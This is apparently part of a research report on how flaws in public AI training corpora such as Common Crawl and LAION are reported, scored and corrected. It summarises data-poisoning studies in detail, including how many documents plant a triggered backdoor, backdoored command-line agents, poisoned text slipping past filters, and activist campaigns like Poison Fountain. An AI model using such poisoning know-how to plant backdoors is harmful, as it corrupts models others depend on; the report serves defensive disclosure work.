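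The policy covers threats to the integrity of data the Foundation hosts, including corruption and unauthorised changes. Whether frontrunning poisoning qualifies is debatable. Almost anyone is allowed to edit Wikipedia, so a bad edit isn't obviously unauthorised, and the software that copies it into a dump is working as designed.

Carlini and colleagues sent their findings about the dumps to researchers at Wikimedia, and it is unclear whether the security team ever opened a ticket. That team names the security address as its main channel for outside reports in the Wikimedia Foundation's *Changes to Security Team Workflow*. A ticket would probably have become public once the team closed it, because closed security tickets do so by default, although a few stay private, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Addressing bug from 2019 information about private security related Phab tickets*.

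Common Crawl's routes are less formal. Common Crawl (2024) invites people to report data errors through its contact page, its Discord server or its Google Group. The last two are for community discussion, so they don't suit a report about working passwords. Common Crawl's *ccdown 0.6.5*, the documentation for a download tool, directs security reports to the organisation's general information address. Common Crawl has so few staff that a report sent there may reach the right person just as quickly as one sent to a dedicated address. But a finder who writes there has no promise of confidentiality and doesn't know when to expect a reply.

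Common Crawl has a good way of telling users about faults. Its *Errata* lists 21 known problems, usually with the range of affected crawls and often with the name of the person who reported the problem. One is a configuration mistake that kept some country-specific domains out of certain crawls between September 2022 and October 2023. Common Crawl also attaches each erratum to the announcements of the affected releases, where someone choosing a snapshot is likely to see it.

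All 21 are technical matters, such as missing files, badly formatted records and a redundant blank line. The list doesn't include the working keys and passwords that Truffle Security found. Common Crawl presumably regards those as part of the web it set out to copy, not as errors in the copying. That is consistent with its minimal curation, but most developers would find a warning about working passwords more useful than one about a blank line.

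LAION's *Questions, answered* offers a form for people who find their own picture in a dataset and want it removed under European privacy law. If LAION can verify the request, it deletes the entry from all the data it controls, including future releases, but it cannot change past releases that people share by torrent. The page gives no contact for security flaws. Carlini and colleagues and Human Rights Watch both reached LAION anyway, so a determined organisation can manage without one. But the removal form is little use to someone reporting thousands of links or a weakness in the list itself.

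### What a dataset host can do

The most visible way to report a problem to Hugging Face is the "Report" option on each repository, which opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. A finder who wants an embargo has to know to email instead. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives an address for security concerns. In Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, a spokesperson gives a different one for content that breaks the platform's guidelines.

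Public reports can be better than private ones when an attack is already under way. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) describes how attackers put cryptocurrency-mining software into Ultralytics, an AI package that other projects relied on. Developers noticed a problem and worked out the cause together in a GitHub thread with over 150 interactions. Disclosure through formal vulnerability databases can take as long as 392 days.

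However, people can easily overlook a public report. Hugging Face's repositories had no separate section for reporting problems, so security reports were mixed in with ordinary questions. Nguyen and colleagues collected about 2.2 million discussions from Hugging Face and GitHub. Only about 1% contained an explicit security term, while a trained classifier judged 14% to be about security. The 14% is a rough figure because the classifier's final test used only 100 posts, but a maintainer who searches for words like "vulnerability" would still miss most of the reports.

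Nguyen and colleagues also read a sample of 753 security posts and found that fixes for data and model problems were scarce and often indirect. They started from models rather than datasets when choosing projects, so the study may not show how dataset maintainers typically respond.

A host's main advantage is that it can act on copies the maintainer doesn't control. After LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a user's copy of what seemed to be the original list was still on Hugging Face. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face staff member yjernite recommended that the uploader update or remove it. LAION could have made the same request, but only Hugging Face could enforce it. Because the request was posted publicly, users could see the warning, but anyone looking for the uncleaned list could also see where to find it. A private email would have been safer in this case.

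If an uploader doesn't cooperate, the host can take stronger measures. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an archived copy of the platform's rules, lists several, including disabling access to the content and suspending the account. Disabling access seems the most useful during an embargo because it stops new downloads while the maintainer prepares a repair, and the host doesn't have to reveal which records are bad.

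A host could also use the hash of a faulty file to find every identical copy on its platform and contact the uploaders. This would miss filtered or reformatted copies, which include most derived datasets. To find those, the host would have to search for the bad records themselves. It cannot reach torrents or files on a developer's own machines.

Malicious datasets also put hosts at risk, because hosts' systems process what people upload. In July 2026, an intruder used a malicious dataset to get into part of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face closed the faulty processing paths and published a notice within days.

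### What AI developers accept

A finder might also report directly to the companies that train models. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies and found that 96 (36%) had no public way to report a vulnerability. Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI-related flaws.

Companies that make their own models did better. Only 8% had no reporting channel, and 48% mentioned AI vulnerabilities or products. The full sample also includes many companies that sell applications or data-science tools, some of which may never train a model on a web-sized corpus. The overall figures therefore make reporting look somewhat harder than it is for someone who finds a flaw in Common Crawl.

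The policies listed data poisoning as an eligible flaw six times and as an excluded one once. Even if the six mentions came from six different companies, that is about 2% of the sample. It's unclear whether those companies meant to include tampering with public datasets or only with their own. The policies listed supply-chain flaws, which might include a faulty dataset from outside, as eligible four times and as excluded once.

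OpenAI's policies mostly concern its own products. It invites finders to report flaws "in our systems", and its policy on CVE identifiers covers vulnerabilities in its products that could compromise its systems, software or data. A poisoned corpus could compromise OpenAI's data, but the flaw would be in someone else's dataset, not in an OpenAI product.

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) started a separate bounty programme for safety problems. It covers agents that attackers can hijack, leaks of proprietary information and abuse of accounts, but has no category for training data. OpenAI may also accept other flaws case by case if they give a direct path to user harm and have specific remedies. Someone who has found poisoned records can propose deleting them as the remedy, but showing a direct path to harm is much harder.

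The passages that Piao and colleagues quote from Anthropic, Google and Meta are also about the companies' own models and products. Anthropic, for example, asks for reports on "model safety concerns" in Claude. Piao and colleagues rate all three among the nine companies most supportive of AI reports, so a finder who reports a flaw in a public corpus is unlikely to get a much better response from other companies.

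The usual reasons for rejecting reports about AI systems would also exclude many corpus flaws. Eight companies turned down problems with no demonstrable impact, and five turned down those that finders could not reproduce. A finder usually can't show that poisoned text has affected a particular model, because the developer hasn't published what it trained on. The developer could check by searching its own copy of the corpus. Requiring proof from the finder puts the burden on the side with less information and would tend to rule out early reports, which are the most useful.

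Ordinary disclosure works better when the flaw shows up in a product. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) cites a case in which Google researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat a word endlessly and it began to output private training data. The researchers told OpenAI, waited the standard 90 days and published. But a fix to ChatGPT would not have removed that data from any corpus.

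Developers may also find flaws themselves. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), the company reports vulnerabilities it finds in other people's software to the vendor or the open-source maintainers. It isn't obvious that a poisoned dataset would count as software. A developer that finds bad records while cleaning a corpus can remove them from its own copy without telling anyone, which would leave them in everyone else's copies.

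### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

Cattell and colleagues think AI models need a disclosure process of their own, partly because everyone expects models to make some mistakes. An easy, repeatable way of getting past a spam filter is worth a formal report, but a single spam email that gets through isn't. Many complaints also concern bias, which the usual definition of a security vulnerability doesn't cover.

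They therefore propose Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, in which a flaw is any unexpected model behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. The developer has to state both in advance in an extended version of the model card, the document that describes a model's uses and limits. The intent is what the system should do, with measurable targets where possible, such as a maximum rate of false alarms for a malware detector. The scope mainly excludes known problems the developer doesn't plan to fix or can't fix within the next year.

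The process then has these steps:

1. The finder submits at least one input, with the output that the model should not have produced, and explains how this contradicts the model card.
2. The developer checks that the examples support the claim, then decides whether the behaviour violates the card. It can reject the report on statistical grounds, for instance because the examples are unrepresentative.
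3. The finder can appeal to an independent panel, which can examine the developer's confidential data without necessarily showing it to the finder.
4. If the developer or the panel accepts the flaw, the system keeps the examples and repeats the test from time to time, in case a later model has the same problem.

A clear written statement of what each corpus is meant to contain would help a finder know which maintainer to tell, because the same page can be a flaw in one dataset and not in another. Hate speech, for instance, is not a flaw in Common Crawl, but it would be in a corpus whose maker promised to filter it out.

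Maintainers could define serious problems as out of scope. CommonPool's curators had warned of sensitive material in advance, so when Hong and colleagues found CVs in the dataset, the curators could have dismissed them as a known issue. A panel that judged the report by the documentation might have had to agree, although the people whose CVs were included had no say in what the documentation said. The process for corpora would need some minimum rules that no maintainer could opt out of, at least for abuse images and working passwords.

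Repeated testing may work even better for corpora than for models. A dated snapshot doesn't change, so everyone who checks it for a bad record gets the same result, whereas a model's output can vary each time. Makers of derived datasets could run the same test on their own versions. The test would be less reliable for a list of image URLs, because the result depends on what the websites serve that day. For abuse images, the system would have to store hashes instead of the images.

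An appeals panel could also help people who cannot get a maintainer to act, such as the person who found their medical records in LAION-5B. But Cattell and colleagues designed the panel for disputes with a single developer who can repair the model. If a panel persuaded Common Crawl to delete a page, FineWeb's makers would still have their copy, and someone would have to raise the problem with them separately.

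The definition of a flaw is an even bigger obstacle, because a poisoned corpus has no behaviour until someone trains a model on it, and a backdoor may stay hidden even then. A finder who had to show a bad output would often report the problem after the best time to fix it. Cattell and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has good tools for tracking which datasets went into a model, and cite the withdrawal of LAION-5B as a reason to build them. Software developers, by contrast, can check whether a faulty library affects them by using a "bill of materials", a list of the components in a program.

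### Passing reports down the chain

Piao and colleagues report that other researchers have called for standard reports, legal protection for finders and a way to relay reports along the supply chain. A standard report would be the easiest of these to adapt. It could name the dataset and release, identify the bad records and explain how to check for them. Common Crawl's errata already contain much of this information.

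The usual legal protection is a safe harbour, a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. Of the policies that mention AI, 67% include one, compared with 18% of the others. But a company can only make this promise about its own systems. Anyone can download a public corpus without breaking into anything, and much of the legal risk comes from its contents. When Truffle Security tested the keys it had found, the accounts belonged to thousands of strangers, so a promise from Hugging Face could not have covered them.

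Corpora most need a relay, and someone has to run it. CERT/CC is an obvious candidate, since it already coordinates cases with thousands of vendors and has an AI response team. It has also dealt with at least one flaw in a trained model, publishing a notice in 2019 after the firm Skylight Cyber found a way around Cylance's malware detector. Cattell and colleagues point out that the problem never got a CVE identifier. That case involved a single, known vendor, whereas for a corpus CERT/CC would first have to find the downstream developers.

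The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, have an agreement to share information. Such an agreement could get a warning to those companies quickly, but would not by itself reach university groups, small developers or most of the people who publish derived datasets. A centre open to every developer would reach more of them, but the warning would be harder to keep secret.

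In the abuse-image cases, C3P was able to do part of a coordinator's job because it had a list of known images and existing contacts with hosting companies. Nobody has an equivalent list of poisoned text, so a coordinator for data poisoning would depend much more on what each finder sends.

### Who should hear first

Whoever coordinates a report has to decide whether to warn some developers before others. The best argument for telling the largest companies first is that their models reach the most people. These companies can leave the affected data out of a training run that is about to start, which is far easier than removing a backdoor from a finished model. Warning five companies also takes less time than finding five hundred, and fewer people would know about the vulnerability.

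Giving only some parties early notice has precedents. Wikimedia's policy mentions giving security patches to "a few trusted partners and distributors" before general release, though the page marks this statement "citation needed". Truffle Security warned the people and providers affected by the worst leaks before it published.

One argument against giving the largest companies early notice is that size is a poor guide to who needs the warning. The leading companies seem to rely increasingly on their own crawlers, while open projects such as Marin get most of their data from public corpora. A small developer may therefore be more exposed to a flaw in Common Crawl than a large one, and less able to find it on its own. Early notice would also give the biggest companies a safety advantage over their competitors because of a flaw in data that everyone shares. Even a few companies can have many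 employees, any of whom might leak the details.

Most Linux distributors got no advance notice of Heartbleed, which delayed the fix for their users. For a corpus, the equivalent of a distributor is the maker of a popular derived dataset, or a host like Hugging Face. If FineWeb's makers remove a poisoned page, everyone who downloads the corrected version benefits, including developers nobody knew to contact. A large AI company that removes the page from its own training data protects only the users of its own models. It would make more sense to tell maintainers and hosts first, and to include AI developers only if they need time to act.

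How long a flaw should stay secret depends on its type. Publishing a working password lets anyone use it, so the provider should have time to revoke it first. Expired domains also call for a delay, because anyone can buy them after learning that a dataset points to them. Poisoned text in an old snapshot needs less secrecy, because the attacker already knows about it and can't change that copy. A coordinator could almost immediately publish which records to remove, and withhold only the details that would help others exploit models already trained on them. Small developers would then have the same chance as large ones to keep the text out of their next model.

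## Rating and recording corpus flaws

When a coordinator publishes a list of bad records, developers have to decide how urgent it is. They may also need to find the notice again a year later, when they choose data for another model. Software advisories usually have a severity score to help with the decision and a CVE identifier to help with the search, but both are hard to apply to a training corpus.

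### Scoring a corpus flaw with CVSS

The usual severity score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which FIRST maintains. It runs from 0 to 10, and scores of 9 or higher are critical. To judge how easy an attack is, the rater considers whether it works over a network, depends on conditions the attacker can't control, requires an account, or needs someone else to act first. The rater also judges the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. A formula turns these judgments into a base score, which users can adjust for their own circumstances or for evidence of real attacks.

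All of this assumes the rater knows which product is vulnerable. For the expired-domain flaw, it could be LAION's list, the img2dataset downloader, or a model trained on the images. The list contains the addresses LAION meant to publish, and the downloader fetches them as designed. The harm appears in the model, which may not exist yet when someone reports the flaw.

The choice greatly affects the score. The table applies the formula from CVSS 3.1, an older but still common version, to a URL-list dataset. Each row assumes an attack over the internet that needs no account and works only if someone downloads the data.

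| What the rater counts as the harm | Base score | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Minor changes to the downloaded data | 4.3 | Medium |
| Serious changes to the downloaded data | 6.5 | Medium |
| Serious damage to the integrity of a model trained on it | 7.4 | High |
| A trained model that gives the attacker full control of a user's computer | 9.6 | Critical |

A rater might also decide that the attack is complex, because the attacker can't control how developers filter the data and train their models. The scores would then range from 3.1 to 8.3. Raters who agree on all the facts about a dataset could rate the same flaw anywhere from low to critical.

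CVSS 4.0, published in 2023, is a better fit. It scores harm to the vulnerable system separately from harm to "subsequent" systems, so a rater could treat the dataset as the vulnerable system and trained models as subsequent ones. An optional field records whether a system can recover after an attack, which is useful for a model with a backdoor, but this field doesn't affect the score.

FIRST's guidance on software libraries deals with a similar problem, since the harm from a faulty library depends on the programs that include it. Under that guidance, raters should assume a reasonable worst case. For a corpus, that would mean rating many flaws critical, because somebody may use the data to train an agent that runs commands on people's computers. If most flaws are rated critical, the score doesn't help anyone decide what to fix first.

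A notice would be more useful if it stated how many records are bad, which releases contain them and what harm they could do. The number of bad records is often the easiest of these to establish, but developers also need to know how many it takes to affect a model.

### How much poison it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest experiment on this question. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models got proportionally more data, at about 20 tokens per parameter. The team mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared, and ran each combination three times.

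At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. The team measured gibberish by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the rise was over 200 at every size by the end of training. A chart in Anthropic's summary of the study shows a rise of about 240 for the smallest model and 400 to 500 for the two largest.

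Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. A maintainer therefore can't dismiss a few hundred poisoned documents just because they are a tiny fraction of the corpus.

One limit of the study is that its backdoor produced gibberish, which is easy to notice and does little harm. The team chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without training the models further. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate test on a 6.9-billion-parameter model, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. Anthropic also says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

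Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a much more dangerous behaviour. They trained command-line agents with a backdoor meant to make them issue a command chosen by the attacker. They pretrained the models on the poisoned corpus, then trained them on clean data in three further stages.

The backdoor survived when poison made up 0.1% of the corpus. With one kind of trigger, the largest agent (4 billion parameters) produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test prompts, and its single-attempt rate was 50.9%. With another kind, these rates were 10.5% and 1.8%. Poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would not detect the backdoor.

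That amount of poison is roughly 500,000 documents. With 250, all five runs scored zero. With 2,500, a 4-billion-parameter model produced the command for 1.4% of prompts. These smaller doses are single runs, and the results are noisy. One 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 50,000 poisoned documents scored 20.8%, higher than any of the three models of that size trained on about ten times as many, although those three were also trained on more clean data. The results don't establish a threshold for this behaviour, but they suggest that 250 documents is not enough for every kind of backdoor.

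It is also unclear whether larger models are more at risk. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, the success rate with the more effective trigger rose from 13.1% for the smallest model to 92.7% for the largest. Graf and colleagues tested a milder behaviour, a preference for one company over its rival, in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. After clean instruction training, the smallest model kept about 40% of the poison's effect, while one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. The studies differed in the behaviour tested and in the later training, so both results may be right.

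Graf and colleagues also estimated how often text that outsiders add to websites would end up in a corpus. They found comments on 3.4% of a sample of Common Crawl pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters. The chance for a page picked at random is therefore:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%

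This treats every page with comments as open to new ones, so the real figure is probably lower.

Counting documents is less useful if the attacker wants to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared poisoned models with matching clean ones and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ. It roughly followed

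Δ ≈ C ε^a

where ε is the poisoned share of the training data, and C and a are numbers fitted to the results. Both were higher for larger models. A higher C means more damage from a given share of poison, but a higher a means the damage falls off faster as the share shrinks. The result therefore doesn't show that large models are especially sensitive to very small amounts. The team also used larger shares of poison than the backdoor studies did.

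Developers might rate a set of bad records by training a small model on them and checking how it behaves. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, show how this test could mislead. They fine-tuned an existing model on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to teach it to answer in German when a trigger appeared, and it never did. When they added 100,000 clean examples, the model answered in German 72% of the time after the trigger. Their explanation is that the clean examples gave the model something to compare the poisoned ones with, so it could learn that the trigger mattered.

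The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones. The experiments involved fine-tuning small models, not pretraining on a web crawl. Still, the same bad records could be harmless in one derived dataset and harmful in another, which is a problem for any score assigned to the records alone.

### What is known of real poisoning

Several groups have announced that they want to poison AI models. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project launched in January 2026 that gives website owners links to faulty code. The owners hide the links in their pages for AI companies' crawlers to find. The project's members state on its website that they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". At launch, nobody knew how many sites would take part or how easily AI companies could filter the material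 out.

Later tests suggest that some Poison Fountain text could get through filtering. *Anti-AI in the Wild* reports that a standard quality classifier rated 42.6% of it as good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of ordinary English pages from a raw crawl. Well-presented code can look like good training data even if it doesn't work. The same paper reports that poisoned datasets from earlier research survived several sets of filters about as often as their clean counterparts, with differences of at most 6.4 percentage points.

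This shows that filters can't reliably stop the campaign, but not that the campaign has damaged a model. Poison Fountain seems to be aimed at lowering models' general quality, an effect that depends on the share of poisoned data. Its supporters would probably need far more than a few hundred pages to noticeably affect a corpus the size of Common Crawl.

A second campaign is based on Reddit. According to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, the wider movement aims to feed future AI systems bad information until they become less useful. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that one Reddit group formed in January had 46,000 followers by August. The follower count indicates interest, but followers don't necessarily post anything.

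The group's best-known success is a false report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, found the claim in DuckDuckGo's AI-generated search results in June. The activists had been posting that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies, and the AI apparently combined this with other sources to produce the claim about Trump. DuckDuckGo uses models from companies such as Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI. Its search answers draw on web pages, so the false posts probably reached the answer through the search results rather than the models' training data.

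Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* gives a clearer example of the difference. It quotes a writer who published an invented ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating it within 24 hours. Stanley's colleagues estimated that new data takes around six months to reach a public model, so despite the title, the chatbots almost certainly found the article by searching the web. Deleting the article should eventually stop them repeating it, whereas a claim learned in training would remain in the model.

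The best evidence that outsiders' text has influenced trained models still comes from the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, whose edits weren't malicious. Nobody appears to have shown comparable influence from the 2026 campaigns. CVSS 4.0 lets a rater record whether attackers have used a flaw, and the appropriate entry for corpus poisoning would currently be "proof of concept".

### Whether a corpus flaw can have a CVE identifier

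The CVE programme defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition doesn't mention datasets, so whether a dataset flaw can receive a CVE identifier largely depends on the type of flaw and whether the organisation assigning the identifier regards a dataset as a product.

A downloader's failure to check files against their hashes has the best case for being recorded as a vulnerability, because the downloader is software and missing integrity checks are already a recognised type of weakness. But img2dataset now offers the check and leaves it off by default, which its maintainer could reasonably call a design choice.

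If an attacker broke into a dataset maintainer's account and changed the official files, the result would be close to an ordinary software compromise. The CVE programme gave an identifier to one such compromise, the 2024 backdoor in the compression tool XZ Utils (CVE-2024-3094). It is harder to argue that a poisoned page in Common Crawl should get an identifier, because the crawler copied the page correctly and Common Crawl doesn't promise that pages are true or safe.

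Other databases cover different parts of the problem:

| Database | What it records | Use for a corpus flaw |
|---|---|---|
| OSV | Affected versions of open-source packages, in a form that software can read | Suits faults in download tools; organised around software packages, not datasets |
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Security, ethics and performance failures in AI | Lets a contributor name a dataset as the affected item |
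| AI Incident Database | Harm or near-harm involving AI systems, mostly from news reports | Suits cases where people have come to harm |
| MITRE ATLAS | Techniques for attacking AI systems, with case studies | Explains a type of attack, but doesn't track affected releases or fixes |

Neither the expired-domain flaw nor the Wikipedia snapshot flaw appears to have a CVE identifier or an OSV record. ATLAS has a case study, "Web-Scale Data Poisoning: Split-View Attack", based on the work of Carlini and colleagues. It would help a developer understand the danger of expired domains, but it wouldn't show whether a particular copy of CC3M has been checked. ATLAS seems to have no case study of the Wikipedia flaw, and it is unclear whether AVID has an entry for either flaw.

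The AI Incident Database covers the abuse images in LAION-5B, which harmed people. The poisoning study is a poor fit for the database because the researchers found no victims. The database is therefore less likely to include a flaw that someone reports before anyone exploits it, as coordinated disclosure intends.

OSV's format may be the best one to adapt. It can identify affected code by its position in a Git repository's history, and Hugging Face also stores datasets in Git repositories. A similar record could list the revisions of a dataset that contain bad data, and a training pipeline could check it automatically. The maker of each derived dataset would still have to file a separate record, because a derived dataset has its own revision history.

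### Common Crawl's errata

The nearest thing to an advisory feed for a major corpus is the errata page that Common Crawl opened in October 2024. Each entry also has its own page. Common Crawl's *Erroneous title field in WAT records* is one of the more complete ones:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Title | Erroneous title field in WAT records |
| Reported by | Robert Waksmunski |
| Problem | If a page has several title elements, the metadata gives the last one instead of the first |
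| Discussion | Links to the original message in the Google Group and to a report in the software's repository |
| Fix | Link to the code change, which took effect with release 2024-42 |
| Affected crawls | 2013-20 to 2024-38 |

A developer can learn from this what is wrong, which releases are affected and where to find the fix. It lacks the severity rating and citable identifier that a good software advisory would have. The fix applies only to new releases, so anyone using an older crawl has to extract the titles again from the original pages.

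The entries on the Common Crawl list vary in quality. Eleven of the 21 name whoever reported the problem. The entry for a file missing from the June 2017 crawl names the crawl in its description but leaves the "earliest crawl" and "latest crawl" fields blank. The list gives 2024-33 as the last release with the title error, while the full entry gives 2024-38. A wrong title rarely matters much, but the same mistake about the last affected release in a notice about poisoned pages would lead some developers to treat an affected release as clean.

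The same format could handle security problems, which no entry covers yet. An entry on Truffle Security's findings could name the December 2024 crawl and advise developers to filter out credentials before training, without saying where any of the credentials were.

### Invented vulnerabilities

A public register is useful only if its entries are true, and in July 2026 the CVE system failed to meet this standard. Berger (2026), in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, examined 55 advisories from one GitHub account and concluded that 54 were fabricated, probably by a language model. Many concerned SQLite, a widely used database program.

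Berger, a researcher at the security company JFrog, compared six of the SQLite advisories with the source code and ran their supposed demonstrations, none of which caused a crash. One advisory attributed the reported flaw to a function that didn't exist in the version it named, and another cited line 3,555 of a file with 2,706 lines.

The six had nevertheless received scores between 7.5 and 9.8. Red Hat, a Linux distributor, briefly scored one of them 10, the maximum, before lowering the score to 7.6. The scores came from applying CVSS to a description, which can be done even if the flaw described does not exist.

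Berger blames the lack of checks. Anyone can request an identifier through a public form run by MITRE, the nonprofit that helps operate the CVE programme, without proving who they are. The US National Vulnerability Database used to examine new entries closely, but cut back on this in February 2024 after a surge in reports. No later step requires anyone to reproduce the bug.

Removing a false entry takes more effort than creating one. A post on the SQLite User Forum (2026) complained that MITRE accepts reports without validation, "but boy do they require validation to get one taken down!" But MITRE acted quickly once the problem became public. On the day JFrog published its analysis, Coopersmith (2026) wrote in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* that MITRE seemed to have rejected the whole batch. If so, it may also have rejected the one advisory that Berger found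 to contain a real bug.

False reports could do more damage to a corpus than to software. A programmer who investigates a false bug report loses some time, but a maintainer who trusts a false list of poisoned pages might delete good data, and makers of derived datasets might copy the deletions. Someone could also use false reports to get a rival's website removed from training data.

A register for snapshots could at least make reports easy to check. Common Crawl's index gives the file and position of every captured page, so the register could require finders to supply both for each bad record. Staff could then confirm within minutes that the text is there, and keep the locations private if the record contains a password. Deciding whether the text is poison would take longer, especially if it reads like an ordinary web page.

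## Correcting a corpus that has already been copied

Suppose a finder has shown that 250 pages in one Common Crawl snapshot are poisoned, and Common Crawl's staff have confirmed it. Common Crawl can correct its own files, but anyone with a mirror, a derived dataset, a private copy or a model trained on those pages has to repair it separately.

The table follows this correction alongside an imaginary one in a software library.

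| | Software package | Corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | A bug in version 2.4.1 of a library | 250 poisoned pages in one monthly snapshot |
| Version | The number 2.4.1 tells users they have the bug | The snapshot has a date, but a derived dataset has its own name and may not say which snapshots it used |
| Patch | A few changed lines of code | A list of pages to remove |
| Update | Users install 2.4.2, often automatically | Each developer filters their own copy, then decides whether to retrain |
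| Proof of installation | A scanner reads the version number | A search can show that the pages are gone from stored data; no equivalent test exists for a trained model |

The list of pages is easy to apply to a dataset that has kept the original web addresses. FineWeb stores each page's address and the name of its snapshot, so its makers could remove the 250 pages with a simple filter. If a dataset has only the text, its maker has to search for the wording and will miss pages that somebody has trimmed or rewritten. Retraining a model on the corrected dataset is also much more expensive than installing a software update, because the developer pays for the whole training run again.

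### The maintainer's options

Deleting the bad records from the official copy protects anyone who downloads it afterwards, but people who already have the data may never notice the change. Torrents are a particular problem. A torrent identifies its files by their hashes, so nobody can correct it in place, and the old version stays available for as long as someone shares it.

The maintainer can also re-release the dataset under a new name or version number, as LAION did with Re-LAION-5B. Users can then tell that there are two versions and which one is better. But they have to download the data again or compare the two versions, which is a lot of work for a dataset as large as a Common Crawl release.

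A removal list identifies the records that users should leave out. It can be a tiny file. Developers can apply it to private copies the maintainer doesn't know about, but they have to find the list first and write a filter for it. A list can also point people to harmful material, which is why LAION did not publish one for its links to abuse material. Publishing hashes of the addresses instead does not fully hide them, because anyone with the old dataset can hash every address in it and look for matches.

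An erratum describes the fault without changing the data. This works well for faults that users can work around themselves. For example, some older Common Crawl releases don't reliably indicate which pages the crawler cut short. Common Crawl's erratum advises users to suspect any page whose content is exactly 1,048,576 bytes long, the size limit at the time. This takes Common Crawl almost no effort, but each user has to add the check.

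For the 250 poisoned pages, a removal list with an erratum pointing to it looks like the best choice. Re-releasing about two billion pages to remove 250 would be out of proportion, and most people with the old files would probably not download the new version.

### The dispute over deletions from Common Crawl

News publishers have spent years asking Common Crawl to delete their articles. Their concern is copyright, but anyone who wanted poisoned pages removed from old releases would face the same obstacles.

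According to a timeline from the trade news site PPC Land, the New York Times asked Common Crawl to remove its articles in July 2023. That November, a spokesperson said Common Crawl had complied. The Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers and other rights holders, made a similar request in July 2024. That December, Common Crawl's lawyer wrote that "approximately 50% of this content has been removed". Other publishers heard that removal was 50%, then 70%, then 80% complete.

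On 4 November 2025, Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic that articles from both groups were still in the archive. According to PPC Land, system logs showed no changes to the archive's content files since 2016. The Atlantic wrote that Common Crawl appeared to be lying to publishers.

Common Crawl's executive director denied the accusation the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025), saying that the foundation acts promptly on removal requests. The foundation stores its pages in WARC files, a format that libraries and archives also use, and Skrenta wrote that it cannot edit these after publication "without breaking their integrity". Instead, it leaves the affected addresses out of later crawls and hides them in its public search tools and indexes. Skrenta added that nobody at Common Crawl had ever called this work instantaneous or complete.

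Old archives are awkward to alter. Cutting out one page would shift every later page in the same file, so their positions in Common Crawl's index would be wrong. Any checksum a user had recorded for the file would no longer match. The page also has entries in the separate metadata and text files, and a large publisher's articles are spread over many releases.

Common Crawl could still delete content by rewriting the affected files, rebuilding the index and publishing new checksums. Its terms of use allow it to remove any crawled content at any time, as publishers have pointed out. Cost may be the real obstacle. In a later legal letter, publishers allege that Common Crawl sometimes confirmed it was complying, then said after long delays that it could not afford to solve the technical problems.

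Skrenta's explanation accounts for part of the confusion. A publisher who searched the index and found "no captures" could reasonably have concluded that the articles were gone, when only the index entries were. The explanation doesn't account for the percentages, and Skrenta did not answer Reisner's questions about where they came from. Hiding index entries also does little to prevent AI training on the articles. It stops people from looking up a particular article, but a developer who processes every file in a release doesn't need the index.

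Also in November 2025, the Dutch anti-piracy group BREIN announced that Common Crawl was removing over two million Dutch news articles, according to Piracy Monitor's *Netherlands*. It is unclear whether Common Crawl was changing the files or only hiding the articles.

### Common Crawl's opt-out list

Common Crawl already had something close to a removal list. In September 2025, it started publishing a registry of every legal opt-out request it received, because many downstream users did not know about the requests (Common Crawl, 2025). A developer could use this registry to filter old releases as well as new ones.

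Publishers thought the registry was too easy to miss. In *Unauthorized Use of Content for AI Purposes* (2026), a letter sent to Common Crawl on 29 April, the US trade body News Media Alliance complained that the registry was one of 27 items at the bottom of the home page. Nothing there told users to avoid the listed content. The Alliance also said that some members had been waiting more than two and a half years for deletions, and asked Common Crawl to remove old content swiftly whenever a publisher requested it. Twenty publishers joined the effort, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, according to Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026).

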